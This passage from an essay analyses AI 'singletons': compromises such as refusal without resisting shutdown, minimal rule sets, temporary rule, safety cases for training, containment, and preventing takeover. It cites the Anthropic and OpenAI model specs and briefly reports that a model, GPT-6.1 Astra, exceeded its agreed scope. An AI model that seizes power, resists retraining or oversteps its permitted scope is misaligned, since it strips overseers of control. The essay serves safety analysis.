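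An AI that refused terrible orders would reduce this risk, but then its own values would matter again. One compromise is to let the AI refuse to act but never resist shutdown or retraining. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the commander wants something terrible and a 10% chance that the AI does. The risk of disaster is then 5% with a fully obedient AI and 10% with a fully autonomous one. If a disaster requires the commander to order it and the AI to agree, the risk is 0.5%, as long as the two failures are statistically independent.

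The initial values might not be safe, since a determined commander could retrain the AI until it stopped refusing orders. To prevent this, several parties who don't trust each other would have to share control of the retraining, and they would need some way to notice if one of them retrained the AI secretly.

### Ruling as little as possible

A singleton's initial values would be safer if there were fewer of them to get wrong. Bostrom's minimal version enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaves people alone. If the makers had an independent 90% chance of getting each rule right, they would have a 73% chance of getting all the rules right with three rules, but only a 12% chance with 20. People with different religions or ambitions could all live under such a singleton, although it would still have to take a position on whom the rules protect.

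A singleton with few rules might still enforce them intrusively. For example, its only rule might be a ban on building weapons that could kill millions. If one person in a million tried to build one each year, the singleton might have to watch all 8 billion people to find about 8,000. If it wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand each year, that would be about 8 million people. Its makers would have to specify limits on enforcement as well as the rules themselves.

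The rule that protects the singleton is the most dangerous. An AI told to prevent rivals might confiscate a few specialized computers, or it might close every university. An AI that put security above everything else would close the universities even if this made a rival only slightly less likely.

A minimal singleton could let people amend its rules by vote, as in Yudkowsky's galactic operating system, which obeys an 80% majority. A high threshold stops a bare majority from abolishing a minority's rights, but it also preserves bad rules. If a quarter of the population voted to keep a rule that benefited them and harmed everyone else, the other 75% could not repeal it.

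Its best feature is that people could check it more easily, because engineers can test three rules in far more situations than they could test a complete morality. They still couldn't be sure that the AI would stop at three rules once it could do anything.

### Giving the power back

A singleton could also treat its power as temporary. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman argued that people who are unsure about morality have a reason to favour a singleton. He said that on many moral views a good future depends on having one, and that a singleton, unlike a wave of colonizers, can be undone.

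The essay *So you’ve taken over the world* imagines the head of an AI project who has ended up ruling everyone and wants to do the right thing. On the first day, the ruler should choose a council of people they look up to and give it a short constitution. The council takes charge after a month unless the ruler amends the plan. Within that month, the ruler should guarantee important rights and draw up a better interim government. Within a year, everyone should have access to superhuman advice from AI. Long-term decisions should have a "release valve" that lets people reverse them if a large majority comes to see them as mistakes.

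The council is there in case the ruler has a stroke or goes mad. The essay also warns that people may be too scared to give an all-powerful ruler honest advice, and suggests protecting some of them so securely that the ruler could not destroy them even in anger. A ruler who did this would arguably no longer head a singleton, because there would be something they couldn't overrule.

The hard part is deciding when to give up power. According to the essay, rushing risks big mistakes, but every day in power adds to the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that handing over today carries a 20% risk of a ruinous war, and that this risk halves every two years as better institutions develop. Suppose also that each year in power carries a 2% risk that the ruler goes permanently wrong. The total risk is 20% if the ruler hands over at once, about 12% if they wait four years and about 19% if they wait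 ten. A ruler who thinks only about the war will always find a reason to wait another year. A fixed date removes that excuse and is easy to check, but it could fall in the middle of a crisis.

An AI might also hold on to power because it can achieve more with more time. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. If an ordinary agent could get 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, it would choose the long run, while an agent trained this way would choose each half the time and collect about 50 coins on average.

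Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much useful work. The sacrifice might be worthwhile in a ruler. But an AI that didn't mind losing power could still hand it to the wrong people, or do great harm before giving it up.

The world would also have to cope after the singleton gave up its power. The technology that gave the singleton its lead would still exist, and the next party to use it might keep the power it gained.

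### If nobody chose the values

These proposals assume that somebody knows a singleton is coming and designs it for that role. An accidental singleton may have been built to write software or do research, so safety depends on how many ordinary systems have values that would be tolerable in a ruler. If 45 of 50 leading projects had been careful to give their systems such values, and all 50 were equally likely to produce the singleton by accident, there would be a 90% chance that it came from a careful project. If each careless project were three times as likely to produce it as each careful one, the chance would be 75%.

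In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without realizing it. Claude may object to instructions and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to avoid correction.

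The constitution also tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Past tyrants needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of those people. Under the constitution, whether power is legitimate depends partly on how someone gained it, whether anyone can hold them to account, and how openly they act. If someone steals the model, Claude should stop helping and become passive.

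OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which the company's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions override those from users. It tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or accumulating resources. It also says that humanity should control how AI is used.

In principle, these rules suit an accidental singleton well, because a system that followed them would not take over the world even if it found that it could. They help less if the system already has that power. Both documents expect a model to accept correction from the company that made it, and a company whose AI nobody can stop is the kind of small group Bostrom worried about. Anthropic's rule against illegitimate power covers this case, but only if the model recognizes it. Power that grows through good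 products and willing customers could look legitimate until very late.

Developers also have to get their models to follow the documents. The Model Spec already required OpenAI's models to stay within an agreed scope when GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond it.

### Slowing down to look

Hanson's idea of slowing an AI near human level would provide a procedure for the checking test. The slowdown should proceed in stages, starting before the AI can hide its aims.

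A project that slows down to run tests can lose its lead to one that doesn't. If capability doubles every week and the leading project stops for four weeks of tests after each doubling, it will take 65 weeks to complete 13 doublings and their tests. A rival that started 13 weeks later and never stopped would finish its 13 doublings in week 26.

A shared limit on AI's abilities would avoid this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models crossed a limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went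 far beyond what people can understand.

The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits. It would measure ability with other tests too, but mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A system could therefore become much more dangerous while its score hardly changed.

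According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI also thinks that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it can be done safely. If every developer complied, this would rule out deliberate attempts, but a system could still begin to improve itself without its programmers intending it, which was the case Yudkowsky feared most.

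### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making this kind of argument earlier, during training. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The earlier timing matters for accidents because a system could become unstoppable before anyone decides to deploy it.

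OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its initial guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognize tests, and keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do.

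IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and judged independently, the chance of a veto would be about 88%. If they all relied on the same misleading evidence, it could stay near 50%. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

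thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure that these measures would be enough, but thought that carrying them out in full would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also admitted that OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" during research, and so relies heavily on isolating its models.

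Isolation makes an accident less likely, but it doesn't improve the values of a system that gets out. A safety case for this risk would also need an argument about what the system would do if containment failed and nobody could stop it. OpenAI's admission suggests that no developer could yet make that argument convincingly.

### Preventing any singleton

People could avoid depending on a singleton's initial values by preventing one from forming, because they can still correct an AI that others can stop. InfoCom reports that OpenAI thinks commercial competition limits the concentration of power. Bostrom noted that wider use of cryptography might make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control. Sharing discoveries would also help in the steep landscapes Yudkowsky described, but not where there are cliffs.

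It is harder to guarantee that nobody ever builds a singleton. Some authority would have to inspect every large computing centre and overpower any project that refused inspection, and that authority might itself be close to a singleton. A treaty between powers that watch each other avoids this problem but is easier to break. Bostrom warned that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly and risky in some situations.

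His main worry about singletons was that a civilization's whole future would depend on one power. In a world of ten independent powers, each might have the same 10% chance of turning out bad as a singleton would. If each power can defend itself, at least one good one will almost certainly survive. If any bad power can destroy all the others, the chance of ruin is 65%, compared with 10% under a singleton. The case for preventing a singleton therefore depends heavily on whether future weapons favour defence or attack.
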